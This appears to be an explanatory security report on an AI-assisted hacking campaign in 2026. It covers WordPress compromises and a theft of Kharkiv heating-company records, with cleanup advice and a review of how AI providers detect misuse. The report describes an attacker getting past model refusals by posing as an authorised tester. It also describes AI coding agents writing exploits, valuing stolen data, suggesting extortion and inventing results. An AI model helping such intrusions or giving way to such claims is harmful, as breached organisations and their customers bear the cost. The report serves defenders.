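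Trusting what the site shows is the common mistake at this step. Patchstack's *Four ways back in* describes a different campaign whose administrator account does not appear in the admin panel, so someone should read the list of users directly from the database. A normal home page is even weaker evidence that a site is clean. The FBI has warned of more than 1,000 hacked WordPress sites that hid ransomware lures in Google's results, and WP Security Ninja notes that an owner could open such a site and see a normal page.

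3. Save the evidence before changing anything. That means the web server's access logs, the database and a full copy of the files, all stored somewhere other than the server. Hosting companies often delete logs after a few weeks, so it pays to ask early. Many owners delete the suspicious file first out of understandable alarm, and lose the date that would have told them when the intruder arrived. Updating can also destroy evidence, because it overwrites WordPress's own files. If the site is still vulnerable, block public access while making the copy, or update first if that isn't possible.

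Logs need careful reading because the web shell in the password botnet rewrote the visitor's address to make the intruder's activity appear to come from the server itself.

4. Remove every way back in, all at once. Patching and leaving the web shell in place is probably the most serious mistake on this list, because the owner then believes the problem is over. The original intruder still has his access, and others may find it. F5's *Azure hosted scanning cluster launches WordPress webshell discovery campaign* describes attackers who skip the break-in and scan the internet for shells that someone has already planted.

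Removing only the shell that a scanner finds can fail too. Dubey (2026), in *Cleaning 60+ WordPress Installs on a Fully-Infected WHM Server*, describes a server with 22 hosting accounts where a file scan would report a site clean, but the rogue administrator accounts were back an hour later. In the password botnet, SOCRadar found a backdoor stored in the site's database that could rebuild itself even after someone had deleted every malicious file. SOCRadar advises checking the database's settings table, list of active plugins and list of users before declaring a site clean. Other sites on the same hosting account need the same check, since an intruder may be able to move between them.

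The host should block public access during this work. A WordPress plugin that displays a "down for maintenance" page usually isn't enough, because a web shell in a separate file can respond without going through WordPress.

5. Replace passwords and keys, but only after the intruder's access has gone. An owner who changes them earlier may simply hand over the new ones. Many people change their own WordPress password and consider this step finished. The full list includes every administrator, the database, the hosting control panel and file transfer accounts, along with the keys that connect the shop to its payment and email services. WordPress also has a set of secret keys in its configuration file, and changing those logs everyone out, including an intruder with a stolen session. In the password botnet, the web shell created a token with full access to the hosting control panel. Such a token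 may keep working after a password change, so the owner has to revoke it separately.

6. Restore from a backup that predates the break-in. The newest backup is tempting, but it may contain the web shell, which is why the date from the logs matters. An older one brings back the old, vulnerable software, and the site should stay closed to the public until someone has updated it. A shop has a further problem, since going back to July's database would lose every order since July. It may have to restore the files and keep the current database, in which case the database checks in step 4 are essential.

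7. Report the break-in. The hosting company should hear first, because it can check other customers on the server, and then the national cybersecurity team. A shop that takes cards should also tell its payment provider. Under EU law, which covers victims in Poland and the Netherlands, an organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach of personal data to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In the United States, the FBI's Countershift campaign, which began at the end of November, is meant in part to simplify reporting, according to Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*.

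If an intruder had administrator access and the logs can't rule out copying, it is sensible to assume he has the customer list, even if the original is intact. Owners of small sites often say nothing about a break-in because their list is still there.

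## The Ukrainian victims, and what to do about stolen records

SOCRadar confirmed that CyberXero copied data from four Ukrainian organisations but did not publish their names. The only one described publicly is a company that supplies heat to homes in Kharkiv. It lost far more records than the other three combined.

### One heating company and three unknown organisations

Дунаев gives the most detailed breakdown of what CyberXero took:

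| Source of the data | What it contains | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv heating company, subscriber database | Personal data, home addresses, account numbers | 564,073 |
| Kharkiv heating company, login logs | Dates and IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) | 213,340 |
| Three other organisations together | No public breakdown | About 64,000 |
| SOCRadar's total | | More than 628,000 |

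The Kharkiv subscriber records make up about 90% of SOCRadar's total. SOCRadar evidently left the Kharkiv log entries out of that total, because the subscriber records and log entries alone add up to 777,413. With the log entries, the total would have been about 841,000. The figure of 64,000 for the other three organisations is what remains after subtracting the subscriber records from SOCRadar's total. That averages about 21,000 each, though nearly all of them may have come from one organisation.

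The sectors of those three are not public either. A reasonable guess is that they are also utilities, because CyberXero's Ukrainian campaign concentrated on energy and other essential services. But the global campaign could also have hit a Ukrainian online shop with an unpatched website, so it would be wrong to say that four energy companies were hacked.

Security companies often leave victims unnamed to avoid drawing other attackers to systems that may still be vulnerable. This probably does little to hide the Kharkiv company, since few companies there heat homes on such a scale. Customers of the other three organisations have no indication that their data is involved.

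### How many people are on the list

The headline of Дунаев's article refers to 628,000 Ukrainians, which treats each record as a person. A heating company normally keeps one account for each home, in one person's name. A family of four may appear as a single record, even though all four live at the address on it. Someone who owns two flats may appear twice.

Kharkiv had about 1.4 million residents before the full-scale invasion of 2022, or around two and a half for every stolen subscriber record. The average Ukrainian household is close to that size, so the database may cover most homes in the city, and more people may live at the stolen addresses than there are records. This estimate is rough because the database could also include closed accounts, business customers or homes outside the city.

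The list is also likely to be out of date in places. Many residents have left Kharkiv since 2022, and many people displaced from elsewhere now rent homes there under a landlord's account. Some accounts are probably still in the name of a parent who has died. Enough entries will be right for a fraudster to use the list, but it is less reliable for finding one particular person.

### Access to customer data and control of the heating

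SOCRadar's findings list seven other energy and utility companies only as targets of reconnaissance. According to Дунаев, they include the operator of the national electricity grid and the country's largest private energy group, which some Ukrainian outlets took to be Ukrenergo and DTEK. Neither company had confirmed this by 13 October, but the guess is good, at least for Ukrenergo, because Ukraine has only one national grid operator. If it is right, CyberXero studied both companies, partly with the help of AI, but did not necessarily get into either.

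SOCRadar's report mentions more than 40 organisations worldwide, but this is also a poor count of victims because it may include companies that CyberXero only studied.

There are no reports that the thefts interrupted heating or electricity anywhere. The lack of reported heating outages is weak evidence that no intruder reached the heating controls, because CyberXero's known activity runs from July to early October and Ukrainian cities usually turn on the radiators from about mid-October. An intruder who had reached the controls in August could have shut off little except hot water.

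Nothing made public suggests that he reached them. The attack on Lviv's heating in January 2024 showed how important it is for a company to keep its customer database well separated from the equipment that controls pumps, valves and boilers. The attack hit Lvivteploenergo, the municipal heating company, and Ukraine's Cyber Security Situation Center learned of it only in April, according to LevelBlue's *The Russia-Ukraine Cyber War Part 3*.

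Dragos, an industrial security company, reconstructed how that attack probably unfolded. The intruders got in through an internet-facing router in April 2023, installed a web shell a few days later, and obtained login details late that year. The heating company had not adequately divided its network, so the intruders could then reach the heating controllers. In January, about nine months after the break-in, they sent commands that left residents without heat for almost two days in freezing weather.

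The Kharkiv company could find out whether it faces the same danger from its own network, but not from the stolen list. Its engineers would need to check whether the computers that hold customer data can connect to the control equipment, whether the same administrator passwords work on both, and whether any contractor has remote access to both.

Attacks on utilities also differ in how soon anyone notices them. When hackers deface a website, as they have done to the site of DTEK's Kyiv business, they replace what visitors see, so the public usually notices within hours. Control of a website doesn't normally give hackers control of the electricity supply, and it may not give them access to customers' data. CyberXero's thefts made no visible change but took a large amount of data. He had apparently studied DTEK, but that isn't enough to connect him with the defacement.

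### What someone could do with the data

So far, the only documented harm to the people on the list is the loss of their privacy. By mid-October, researchers had seen no sign of anyone selling or publishing the database. But a private sale would leave no public trace, and people who lose money to a fraudulent caller rarely learn where the caller got their address.

Fraud is the most likely consequence. A caller might say he is from the heating company, read out the customer's address and account number, and say that the customer owes money or that the bill has been recalculated. He then asks for a card number and the code the bank has just texted. The account number makes the story believable because customers assume only the company knows it. Fake paper or electronic bills could work the same way, with the correct name, address and account number above the criminal's bank details.

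The published descriptions mention neither debts nor telephone numbers, although "personal data" could cover both. Without phone numbers, a fraudster would have to match the names against another stolen list before calling anyone. Ukrainian and foreign criminals have plenty of such lists, so the extra step would slow them down more than stop them. Knowing who really owes money would make the calls even more convincing. A utility whose website shows the balance to anyone who enters an account number should therefore add another check.

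Attackers have already impersonated Ukrainian energy companies. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Хакери атакують держустанови через фейкові листи від ДТЕК* reports a warning from CERT-UA about a group it calls UAC-0050, which sent government bodies malicious emails disguised as messages from DTEK Energo. Nothing links those emails to CyberXero or to the stolen records. But they show that attackers expect Ukrainians to open a message from an energy company, and one containing the reader's own account number would be even harder to dismiss.

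Names and home addresses together also create a physical risk, which SOCRadar warned of separately, as Дунаев reports. Kharkiv is about 30 kilometres from the Russian border and under regular attack. The list could help someone find a particular person, such as an army officer, a local official or one of their relatives. It would be of little use for choosing which buildings to bomb, since maps already show those.

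No one has reported such a use of the Kharkiv data. But in 2022 the Associated Press reported that Russian soldiers in occupied Bucha had hunted for people named on lists prepared by intelligence services. Kharkiv is not occupied, and a Russian agency would first have to obtain the database. It is still not known who CyberXero's customers are. Intimidation would not require occupying the city. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, has warned about callers who pose as its officers and pressure people into carrying out sabotage for Russia. Such a caller has an advantage if he already knows where his victim lives.

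The login logs could matter too, but it is not public whose logins they record. An IP address usually reveals the country a person is connecting from, and often the approximate area. If the logins are customers' and can be matched to their accounts, regular logins from Germany would suggest that a family has moved there and that its flat may be empty. If they are employees' logins, they show when and from where staff connect to the company's systems, which would interest anyone planning a second break-in.

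### The silence, and what the law requires

By 13 October, the affected companies and Ukraine's cybersecurity agencies had still said nothing publicly. They may have been talking to each other in private, since Ukrainian law requires some organisations to report an attack to the state but doesn't require them to tell their customers.

The duties below are those in Ukraine's main laws as they stood in 2025.

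| Whom to tell | Who had to tell them | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-UA | Owners and managers of designated critical infrastructure | Without delay, with no fixed number of hours in the law |
| The parliamentary human rights commissioner, who supervises data protection | No general duty | None |
| The people whose data was stolen | No general duty | None |
| The police or the SBU | Usually voluntary | None |

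The 2017 cybersecurity law requires organisations that the state has designated as critical infrastructure to inform CERT-UA. A company heating much of a large city would almost certainly qualify, but a small utility or an online shop might not. It is therefore uncertain whether even this duty applies to the three unidentified organisations.

The rules have changed since 2017. Law No. 4336, passed in March 2025, reorganised the protection of state and critical systems and strengthened the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP), the agency to which CERT-UA belongs. In its report on the first half of 2025, SSSCIP called the changes important for the country's resilience. *Огляд національної системи кібербезпеки України 2025*, a review published by the National Security and Defence Council, discusses the shifting "balance of power" between the main agencies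 in its chapter on the law. A utility that isn't sure which agency is responsible can start with CERT-UA.

Ukraine's personal data law of 2010 obliges an organisation to protect the data it holds, but it contained no general requirement to tell customers or anyone else after a theft. The penalties were also small. An official whose failure to follow the rules led to unlawful access faced a fine of at most 17,000 hryvnias (roughly 400 dollars) for a first offence. A company could therefore avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet, with little legal risk.

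In November 2024 parliament approved a replacement, bill 8153, at first reading. The bill follows the EU's data protection rules. Besides the 72-hour notice to the regulator, those rules require an organisation to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Any organisation handling a breach now should check whether the bill has become law and when its duties begin.

EU law probably doesn't help the victims either. Many former residents of Kharkiv live in Poland or Germany, but the EU's rules cover a foreign company only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A company that heats a flat in Kharkiv probably does neither, even if the owner pays from Berlin.

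### What an affected organisation should do

These steps apply to the four organisations, and the earlier ones also to the seven that CyberXero studied.

1. Report to CERT-UA before the internal investigation is complete. It takes reports through a form on its website, by email and by telephone. A useful first report says when the organisation noticed the problem, which systems are affected and whom to call, and includes any suspicious addresses or files. Managers often wait until they know exactly what happened. By then the logs may have gone, and CERT-UA has lost the chance to warn other utilities that the same intruder is studying.

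2. Find out how the intruder got in, and assume he will come back. SSSCIP reported that in the second half of 2025 some attackers returned to systems they had already broken into, possibly to check whether their access, the original flaw or the stolen passwords still worked. Restoring the affected server without fixing the cause leaves it open to exactly this kind of visit. A seller of access has an extra reason to look in again, because a buyer will want to know that the login works.

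3. Inspect the connections to control equipment, even if all the evidence points to the customer database. A heating company should do this before winter if it can. During the season, engineers may be reluctant to disconnect anything, so they should at least close remote access that nobody needs and make sure that staff can operate the equipment by hand.

4. Work out what was stolen from the database itself. The organisation needs to know which fields were in the copied tables, how recent the newest entry is and how many different people appear. It can ask SOCRadar or CERT-UA for a sample to compare with its own records. Repeating the figure from the news would be quicker, but customers need to know whether the thief has their phone numbers, and a total can't tell them.

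5. Stop using the stolen details to identify customers. If a call centre accepts an address and an account number as proof of identity, anyone with the list can now pose as the customer and perhaps change the contact details or ask for a refund. This is easy to overlook because the call centre was not part of the break-in.

6. Tell the customers, whether or not the law requires it. A notice should list the stolen details, say what the company will never ask for on the phone, and give the number to call with doubts. Printing it on the next bill and posting it at payment offices will reach people who don't use the website. A text message with a link would be a mistake, since fraudsters will send the same thing. The usual wartime argument for silence is that publicity helps the enemy, and it is a good argument for withholding the details of a weakness that engineers are still repairing. The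 intruder already knows which data he took, so telling its owners gives him nothing.

7. Report the crime to the police, and to the SBU if there are signs of espionage or sabotage. CERT-UA deals with the technical side and doesn't prosecute anyone. The police can also demand records from the companies that rented out the servers.

Smaller utilities may not have the staff for all this. OpenAI offered Ukraine AI tools for cyber defence in September 2026, before SOCRadar published its findings. Such tools could help a short-handed team search months of logs or find flaws in its own software, but they can't bring back copied data. A utility would also have to decide whether to let an outside service process logs that contain customers' details.

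### What a customer can do

Customers can't get the data back, and changing an account number would require the company's cooperation, so the practical aim is to make the data less useful to a criminal. Most of the measures below come from Дунаев. They are sensible for customers of any Ukrainian utility, because three of the victims remain unidentified.

- Hang up on any call about a debt, a disconnection or a recalculated bill, and call back on the number printed on an official bill. A caller who knows the address and account number has proved nothing. The number shown on the phone's screen is no proof either, because criminals can fake it.
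- Never read out card details or a code from a text message. The company doesn't need them to accept a payment.
- Pay through the bank, the company's official website or a payment office, as usual, and ignore payment links in messages. On a paper bill, compare the recipient's bank details with those on an older one. If they have changed, ask the company before paying.
- Change the password for the utility's website, starting with any password that also opens an email or bank account. No one has said publicly that CyberXero took customers' passwords, so this is a precaution.
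- Warn relatives who are likely to answer such a call, particularly older people whose names are on the account. A person who has moved abroad should also warn whoever now lives in the flat or looks after it.

Customers don't need to cancel their bank cards because of this theft alone, since the public descriptions of the Kharkiv data don't mention card numbers. Those who have already lost money are best off calling their bank first, on the number printed on the back of the card. They can then report the fraud through the cyber police website or by dialling 102. If a scammer who phoned knew their account number, it helps to mention that, because several such reports from one city would be the first real evidence that somebody is using the list.

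A customer can also write to the company and ask what data it holds. The 2010 law gives people the right to an answer within 30 days, and to complain to the human rights commissioner or go to court if they don't get one. The letter can also ask whether the data was stolen, although the right to an answer clearly covers only the first question. People with reason to fear being found, such as soldiers' families, can assume their address is known and talk to the relevant unit or employer about home security without waiting for the reply.

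## What the AI did and what people did

CyberXero had 51 AI agents on his main computer, but SOCRadar calls the campaign that took the Kharkiv heating company's customer list "manual". Both can be true, because an operator can leave some stages of an attack to software and do others himself. The Hacker News reported that he used Claude Code on his workstation and PentAGI on the server that ran Cobalt Strike.

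### What 51 agents means

Claude Code lets a user define helpers called subagents. Each one is a text file with a name, a note on when to use it, instructions and a list of permitted tools. When the main session reaches a job that matches the note, it starts the subagent, which does the job separately and returns a summary. A software company might have one subagent for reviewing code and another for writing tests. CyberXero's agents probably worked similarly, with roles in the four kinds of work The Hacker News lists: scanning, exploit chaining (combining several flaws into one attack), reconnaissance and post-exploitation.

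The number 51 therefore most likely counts written roles, not programs attacking at the same time. Adding another role takes a few minutes, and programmers share large collections of ready-made ones online.

Dividing the work among subagents helps because a model can take in only so much text at once, and a scan of thousands of sites produces far more. A subagent can read one batch of results and pass on the few lines that matter. The files also mean the operator doesn't have to explain each job again, which would have helped CyberXero, who kept restarting his sessions.

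More agents don't necessarily make an attacker more dangerous. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes a single operator who used 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

### PentAGI and Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike's hidden program contacts the attacker's team server at intervals, collects any waiting commands and sends back the results of earlier ones. Normally, a person at the team server chooses the commands.

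PentAGI automates much of that decision-making. The user names a target and a goal, and a language model breaks the goal into tasks, runs standard security tools, reads their output and picks the next step. According to The Hacker News, CyberXero linked PentAGI to Cobalt Strike to carry out penetration tests and generate payloads, the malicious programs that run on victims' machines.

Attackers could automate both jobs before PentAGI existed. Cobalt Strike has produced payloads from a menu since 2012, and its users have long written scripts to control it. A language model can do more than a script because it can read an unfamiliar error message and try another approach. It isn't clear how much CyberXero gained from this, because the press accounts don't link PentAGI to any particular victim. PentAGI may have been central to some break-ins or little more than an experiment.

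It is also unclear which model PentAGI used. PentAGI has no model of its own and can use models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or one that runs on the user's own hardware. The Hacker News reported that CyberXero's setup went through "an AI provider API", which lets a program send requests to an AI company's model. That could describe almost any commercial model, so PentAGI's work shouldn't be assumed to be Claude's.

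### From choosing targets to selling access

According to Дунаев, software chose the targets in the global campaign, and the agents helped to find them. In Ukraine, a person decided to target energy companies, but a model could have supplied the list of utilities, since their names are public. The session logs should show whether the operator named the companies or asked for suggestions.

There is clear evidence that AI was used for scanning, but it probably mattered least there, because an ordinary script can do the same job. A model takes seconds to respond and costs money at every step, so a sensible operator would have it write or adjust a scanner and then run the scanner on its own. The large automated run planted a web shell about every two seconds, which looks like a script repeating one routine.

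AI probably had some part in breaking into the WordPress sites, since CyberXero used Claude Code to chain exploits. That part may have been small, because working attack code for wp2shell was circulating within days of the fix and CyberXero only needed to adapt it. Trying common passwords on many accounts doesn't require AI. A person directed the break-ins in the Ukrainian campaign, although he may have had help from a model.

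Once inside a system he has never seen, an intruder has to work out which machines matter, where the customer data is and which accounts can read it. This can take days, but a model can shorten it because it reads unfamiliar code and database layouts quickly. Some of the best evidence that CyberXero used AI at this stage is that the model refused to install a backdoor, which an intruder normally wants only after getting in. CyberXero must therefore have asked the model for help with at least some post-exploitation work, though the refusal doesn't show whose system he was in at the time.

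Copying the data was probably the easiest part. A standard database program can export half a million subscriber records with a single command, and for about twenty years attackers have had free tools that extract whole databases through SQL injection. A model could have found the right table or written the export command. The Hacker News doesn't list copying data among the agents' jobs, but it does list post-exploitation, which often includes it.

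There is no public evidence of AI in the selling stage, which CyberXero may not have reached with the Ukrainian data.

### What "manual" leaves open

SOCRadar's description of a "manual" campaign would fit an operator who typed every command himself, or one who directed Claude Code one step at a time and read each result before going on. In the second case, the AI could have done much of the technical work in Ukraine while a person made the decisions.

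Other attackers have worked this way. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes affiliates, who carry out attacks using a ransomware gang's software. They used human-approved AI workflows to break into systems at the edge of company networks and steal data, so neither "automated" nor "manual" describes the attacks well. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

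CyberXero's Ukrainian thefts most likely also involved some AI assistance under close human direction. He had reconnaissance agents on his main computer, and he probably would have used them on his most difficult targets. But this is an inference from how he usually worked. A log of the session in which someone copied the heating company's database would be much better evidence.

Paganini's headline therefore went too far, but in his summary he wrote only that the agents "support cyberattacks". The Hacker News' headline, on the use of Claude Code in a campaign that stole the records, is accurate because it leaves open who or what stole them. An analyst writing a briefing could safely say that CyberXero stole the data during an operation that used AI agents, and that the agents' part in the four thefts is not publicly known.

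### How much the AI added

The same operator could probably have carried out most of the WordPress campaign without AI. Attackers were exploiting new flaws within hours long before language models could write attack code. In October 2014 the makers of Drupal, a rival to WordPress, fixed an SQL injection flaw. Their security team later told owners to assume that attackers had taken over any site not patched within seven hours of the fix's release. So the speed and scale of an attack don't show on their own that AI was involved.

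It is harder to say how far AI can replace skill. The best evidence that it can comes from the security research group OALABS, whose work is described in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). OALABS studied more than 1,000 of a novice's sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. He had copied the tools onto a server he had hacked. The server's owner discovered the break-in and gave the researchers a copy of the novice's working folder.

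The novice's instructions were vague, and some were little more than orders to look over a target. Claude researched the exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote attack code, checked that the access worked and collected data. He broke into at least 14 companies this way. After each successful break-in, Claude drafted a report that included an estimate of what the stolen data was worth. After both tools had blocked some of his requests, Claude eventually suggested ways to profit from the data, such as extortion. The researchers found no confirmation in the logs that he had earned anything.

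Using AI did not stop the attacker from carelessly revealing who he was. He asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name and education, and later confirmed his home internet address while investigating a possible attack on one of his own machines. The researchers concluded that he was a young man in Addis Ababa.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, studied a collection of attackers' AI logs. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), it found that AI helped experienced hackers with work such as automating the search for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, but that novices struggled to get beyond building tools for an attack.

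One of the less experienced hackers in the Talos research got further. He was a French speaker, and Cisco thought he was a novice or intermediate software developer. He used AI to turn public information about a flaw called React2Shell into an automated system for stealing login details. He scanned 9,180 machines and took login details and source code from 54 of them, about 0.6%.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The OALABS novice could break into companies but, as far as anyone knows, couldn't make money from his access, so he also got stuck before the end of an attack, though later than most.

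CyberXero seems closer to the experienced hackers in the Talos research. He ran eight machines, used Cobalt Strike and did long reconnaissance on difficult targets. He carelessly left a folder open, but skilled people make that mistake too. AI probably helps someone like him more by saving time than by supplying knowledge he lacks.

Gambit Security's study of the card thief found that he spent between $3.13 and $79.31 on AI for each company he attacked in September 2026. Even at the highest amount, attacking 100 companies would have cost about $7,900, or less than $300 for each of the 27 he is known to have compromised. A company that hires a professional to test its own defences usually pays thousands.

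The $300 isn't the full cost of a break-in, because the thief also had to pay for servers and spend his own time. The OALABS novice may have paid nothing for the AI, because he used installations stolen from other people, whose accounts were presumably charged. There is no comparable figure for CyberXero, but SOCRadar might be able to estimate one, since Claude Code's session logs normally record how much text the model processed, and the price is usually based on that.

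The AI saves less work when a person has to spend time correcting its mistakes. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, a few of them successfully. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Somebody also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes invented login details or claimed to have obtained secret information that was actually public.

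Such errors would have mattered much less in CyberXero's global campaign than in Ukraine. A false result on one of 4,708 websites matters little, because the software moves on to the next. Inside an energy company, a clumsy command can set off an alarm and waste weeks of preparation. That would be a good reason to work by hand there, although CyberXero's actual reason is unknown. Counting the failed commands and invented results in his logs would help show how much supervision the agents needed.

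AI made more of the decisions in the extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025. The extortionist gave Claude Code a file describing his preferred methods, but Anthropic considered the file only a guide. Claude Code still made decisions about how to get into networks, which data to copy and how to word ransom demands to put psychological pressure on each victim.

| Attacker | Source | Organisations | Money |
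|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | Anthropic, August 2025 | At least 17 affected | Some ransom demands above $500,000 |
| Novice | OALABS, June 2026 | At least 14 breached | No confirmed profit |
| Card thief | Gambit Security, September 2026 | Up to 100 attacked, at least 27 breached | $3.13 to $79.31 in AI costs per company attacked |
| CyberXero | SOCRadar, October 2026 | Four in Ukraine lost data; 429 admin panels reached in one run | No known sale of the Ukrainian data |

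CyberXero has the fewest confirmed data thefts in this table, despite his 51 agents. Counting the 429 admin panels would put him far ahead, but getting into a small shop's panel usually takes much less work than stealing data from a company's network. The investigators also counted different things, so the table can't rank the attackers by skill or by how much AI helped them.

### A faster way to run old attacks, or a second pair of hands

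AI may have given CyberXero a faster way to run attacks that criminals already knew, which would fit CISA's view of AI attack frameworks in general. Without the agents, he could still have run scripts against WordPress sites and worked by hand in Ukraine, only more slowly. The way he divided the work also supports this interpretation. SOCRadar describes the automation as concentrated on websites, where it was least needed. If AI had given him a new ability to break into well-defended companies, he would have had good reason to use it on Ukrainian utilities, where access is likely to be worth most.

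The case for giving AI more credit is that one person would struggle to do all this alone in the time. Even a largely automated campaign needs somebody to find new targets, adapt attack code, sort the results and replace servers. Careful reconnaissance of a utility can take weeks, and CyberXero studied or stole from 11 Ukrainian organisations in roughly three months of known activity. If agents handled the routine work on websites and read through the reconnaissance results, he could have kept both campaigns going and concentrated on the decisions that needed his attention.

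Other cases from 2026 make this plausible. Anthropic reported in September that individuals were attacking many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The card thief attacked as many as 17 companies a day on average, a pace that is hard to imagine one person keeping up by hand. The operator Acronis described also worked alone.

This second reading depends on CyberXero being one person or a very small group, which nobody has established. The broker whose server CloudSEK examined also combined break-ins around the world with thefts from Ukrainian companies, and AI may not be needed to explain how he did it. He exploited internet-facing equipment and collected login details, as brokers did long before AI agents existed. But his Ukrainian attacks came late in the period CloudSEK studied, so he may have turned to them after most of his other work, whereas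 CyberXero ran both campaigns at once.

The two readings are compatible, since saving time on familiar attacks could let one person take on a second campaign. The first has better support for now because it relies only on what researchers have already documented. SOCRadar could test the second with the logs it holds. If one person wrote the instructions for both campaigns, and the agents were working on websites during the hours he spent on Ukrainian targets, AI probably made it possible for him to run both. If several people wrote the instructions, or most of the agents never ran, it probably didn't.

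The answer matters especially to smaller utilities. Many of them have had some protection because skilled intruders have limited time and usually gain more by spending it on larger companies. If agents can take over most of the routine work, an intruder can spend weeks on a company he would once have skipped.

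## What an AI company can detect and stop

Claude Code sends text to Anthropic's servers at every step, so Anthropic could in principle have seen part of CyberXero's operation while it was running. His victims had at most some odd requests in their logs. But Anthropic might not be able to recognise an attack in the text, or might recognise it too late.

The Hacker News reported that CyberXero got past refusals by presenting his attacks as authorised testing. A model usually cannot check such a claim.

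### Why a lawful test looks like a crime

A hired tester and an intruder may run the same commands, and the only difference is whether the owner gave permission. If the potter with the online mug shop hired a tester, her permission would be in the emails between them. The tester could show the model a copy, but anyone can fake one in a few minutes. A careful testing firm phones the owner and checks that she controls the site, which a model generally can't do during a coding session.

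The number of targets can help distinguish an attack from authorised testing. A tester normally has a short list of systems and a fixed period, so someone who attacks 4,708 unrelated websites in one run almost certainly lacks permission. Organisations such as Shadowserver lawfully scan much of the internet to warn the owners of vulnerable machines, but they don't plant web shells.

CyberXero's Ukrainian campaign had the more serious targets, but it would probably have been harder for the model to recognise as an attack. A person who spends weeks studying a handful of energy companies and then moves carefully is behaving much as a hired security tester would.

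### Refusals

A refusal can stop a step before it happens. It works best on requests with an obvious purpose, such as the backdoor that Claude declined to install for CyberXero, and it probably matters most when the person couldn't do the step themselves. It works badly on requests that look harmless alone, such as a list of a shop's administrators or a copy of a database table, which web developers ask for every day. An attacker who is refused can also do the step by hand or try another tool, and CyberXero had one, PentAGI, on a second machine.

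Refusals also get in the way of lawful work, such as reverse engineering, which means taking a finished program apart to learn how it works. Security researchers do it to find flaws before criminals do. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media, says Claude Code users have run into safety checks when they ask it to turn programs back into readable code. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* mentions similar complaints about the model Claude Opus 5.5. These users' reports don't show how often Claude refuses lawful security work, so it is hard to judge how much refusals hinder it.

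### Checks across a whole account

A request to export a customer table may look routine until a provider sees that the same account has just scanned several energy companies and asked for a backdoor. Reviewing an account's whole history lets a provider notice patterns that no single conversation reveals. Repeated refusals are one of the easier signs to look for.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that its automated checks and investigators had found, and that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they organise the AI's work across an attack, rather than by their technical skill. Anthropic then updated its classifiers, the automatic filters that flag suspicious activity, to look for such users.

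By that standard, CyberXero should have been easy to notice. Whenever one of his 51 agents ran, Anthropic's servers would have received its written instructions along with the task. But a professional testing firm has good reason to organise its agents in the same way.

Stolen access is a bigger gap. Programs use an AI company's models through an API key, which charges the work to its owner's account. When someone steals a key, most of the account's history is still the owner's innocent use. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described suspected members of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that his requests blended in with the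 owners' normal traffic. He got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations, and broke into at least four websites through an undocumented WordPress flaw.

It isn't clear from the public accounts whether CyberXero paid for his own access. If PentAGI ran on another company's model, neither that company nor Anthropic could have seen the whole operation.

One drawback of these checks is that honest customers lose some privacy. Businesses send AI companies their source code and sometimes their customers' details, and a provider that looks harder for attackers has to examine more of that material.

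### Verifying security professionals

A provider can ask security workers to prove who they are and then relax the restrictions for those it approves. This lets the provider be stricter with everyone else without blocking the people who defend networks.

But proving an identity does not prove permission. One of the suspected ShinyHunters attackers claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic identified two of the people behind a separate Chinese espionage operation as computing students, one of whom had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. That student and the ShinyHunters attacker might both have passed a check of their professional background. Identity checks are also open to fraud. A Russian-speaking criminal in the same report lured people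 to imitation verification pages, let them complete a genuine check and took over the verified session. He did this to get into other online services, but AI companies face a similar risk.

A provider could instead check whether the user controls the target. Search engines already do something similar by asking a website's owner to place a code on the site. If Claude Code had required such a code before every attack on a website, CyberXero could not have used it directly against thousands of strangers' shops. He could still have asked it to write a scanner and then run the scanner himself. An intruder who had already reached a site's admin panel could also have placed the code.

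The burden falls mainly on people without an employer to vouch for them, such as students and hobbyists. It could also fall on the only technician at a small Ukrainian utility who finds an intruder on a Saturday night and can't wait several days for approval to get help reading malicious code.

### Bans

Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案*, put the figure for the first half of 2026 at 11.4 million, almost eight times as many. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so they are almost no help in measuring hacking. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, noted that the September report gives no broader figures for the scale of the misuse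 Anthropic detects.

Banning an account stops the work done through it, but a determined user opens another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks that resell access to Claude through fraudulent accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts. The customers in that case were AI developers who wanted to copy Claude's abilities, but hackers also buy access from resellers. If a hacker is using a stolen key, disabling it also interrupts the business it belongs to.

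Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and about one in ten (42,000) succeeded. 新智元 treats this as a sign that appealing is nearly pointless, but it could equally mean that most of the bans were correct. Successful appeals amount to less than half a percent of all bans, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate because many people banned by mistake never appeal.

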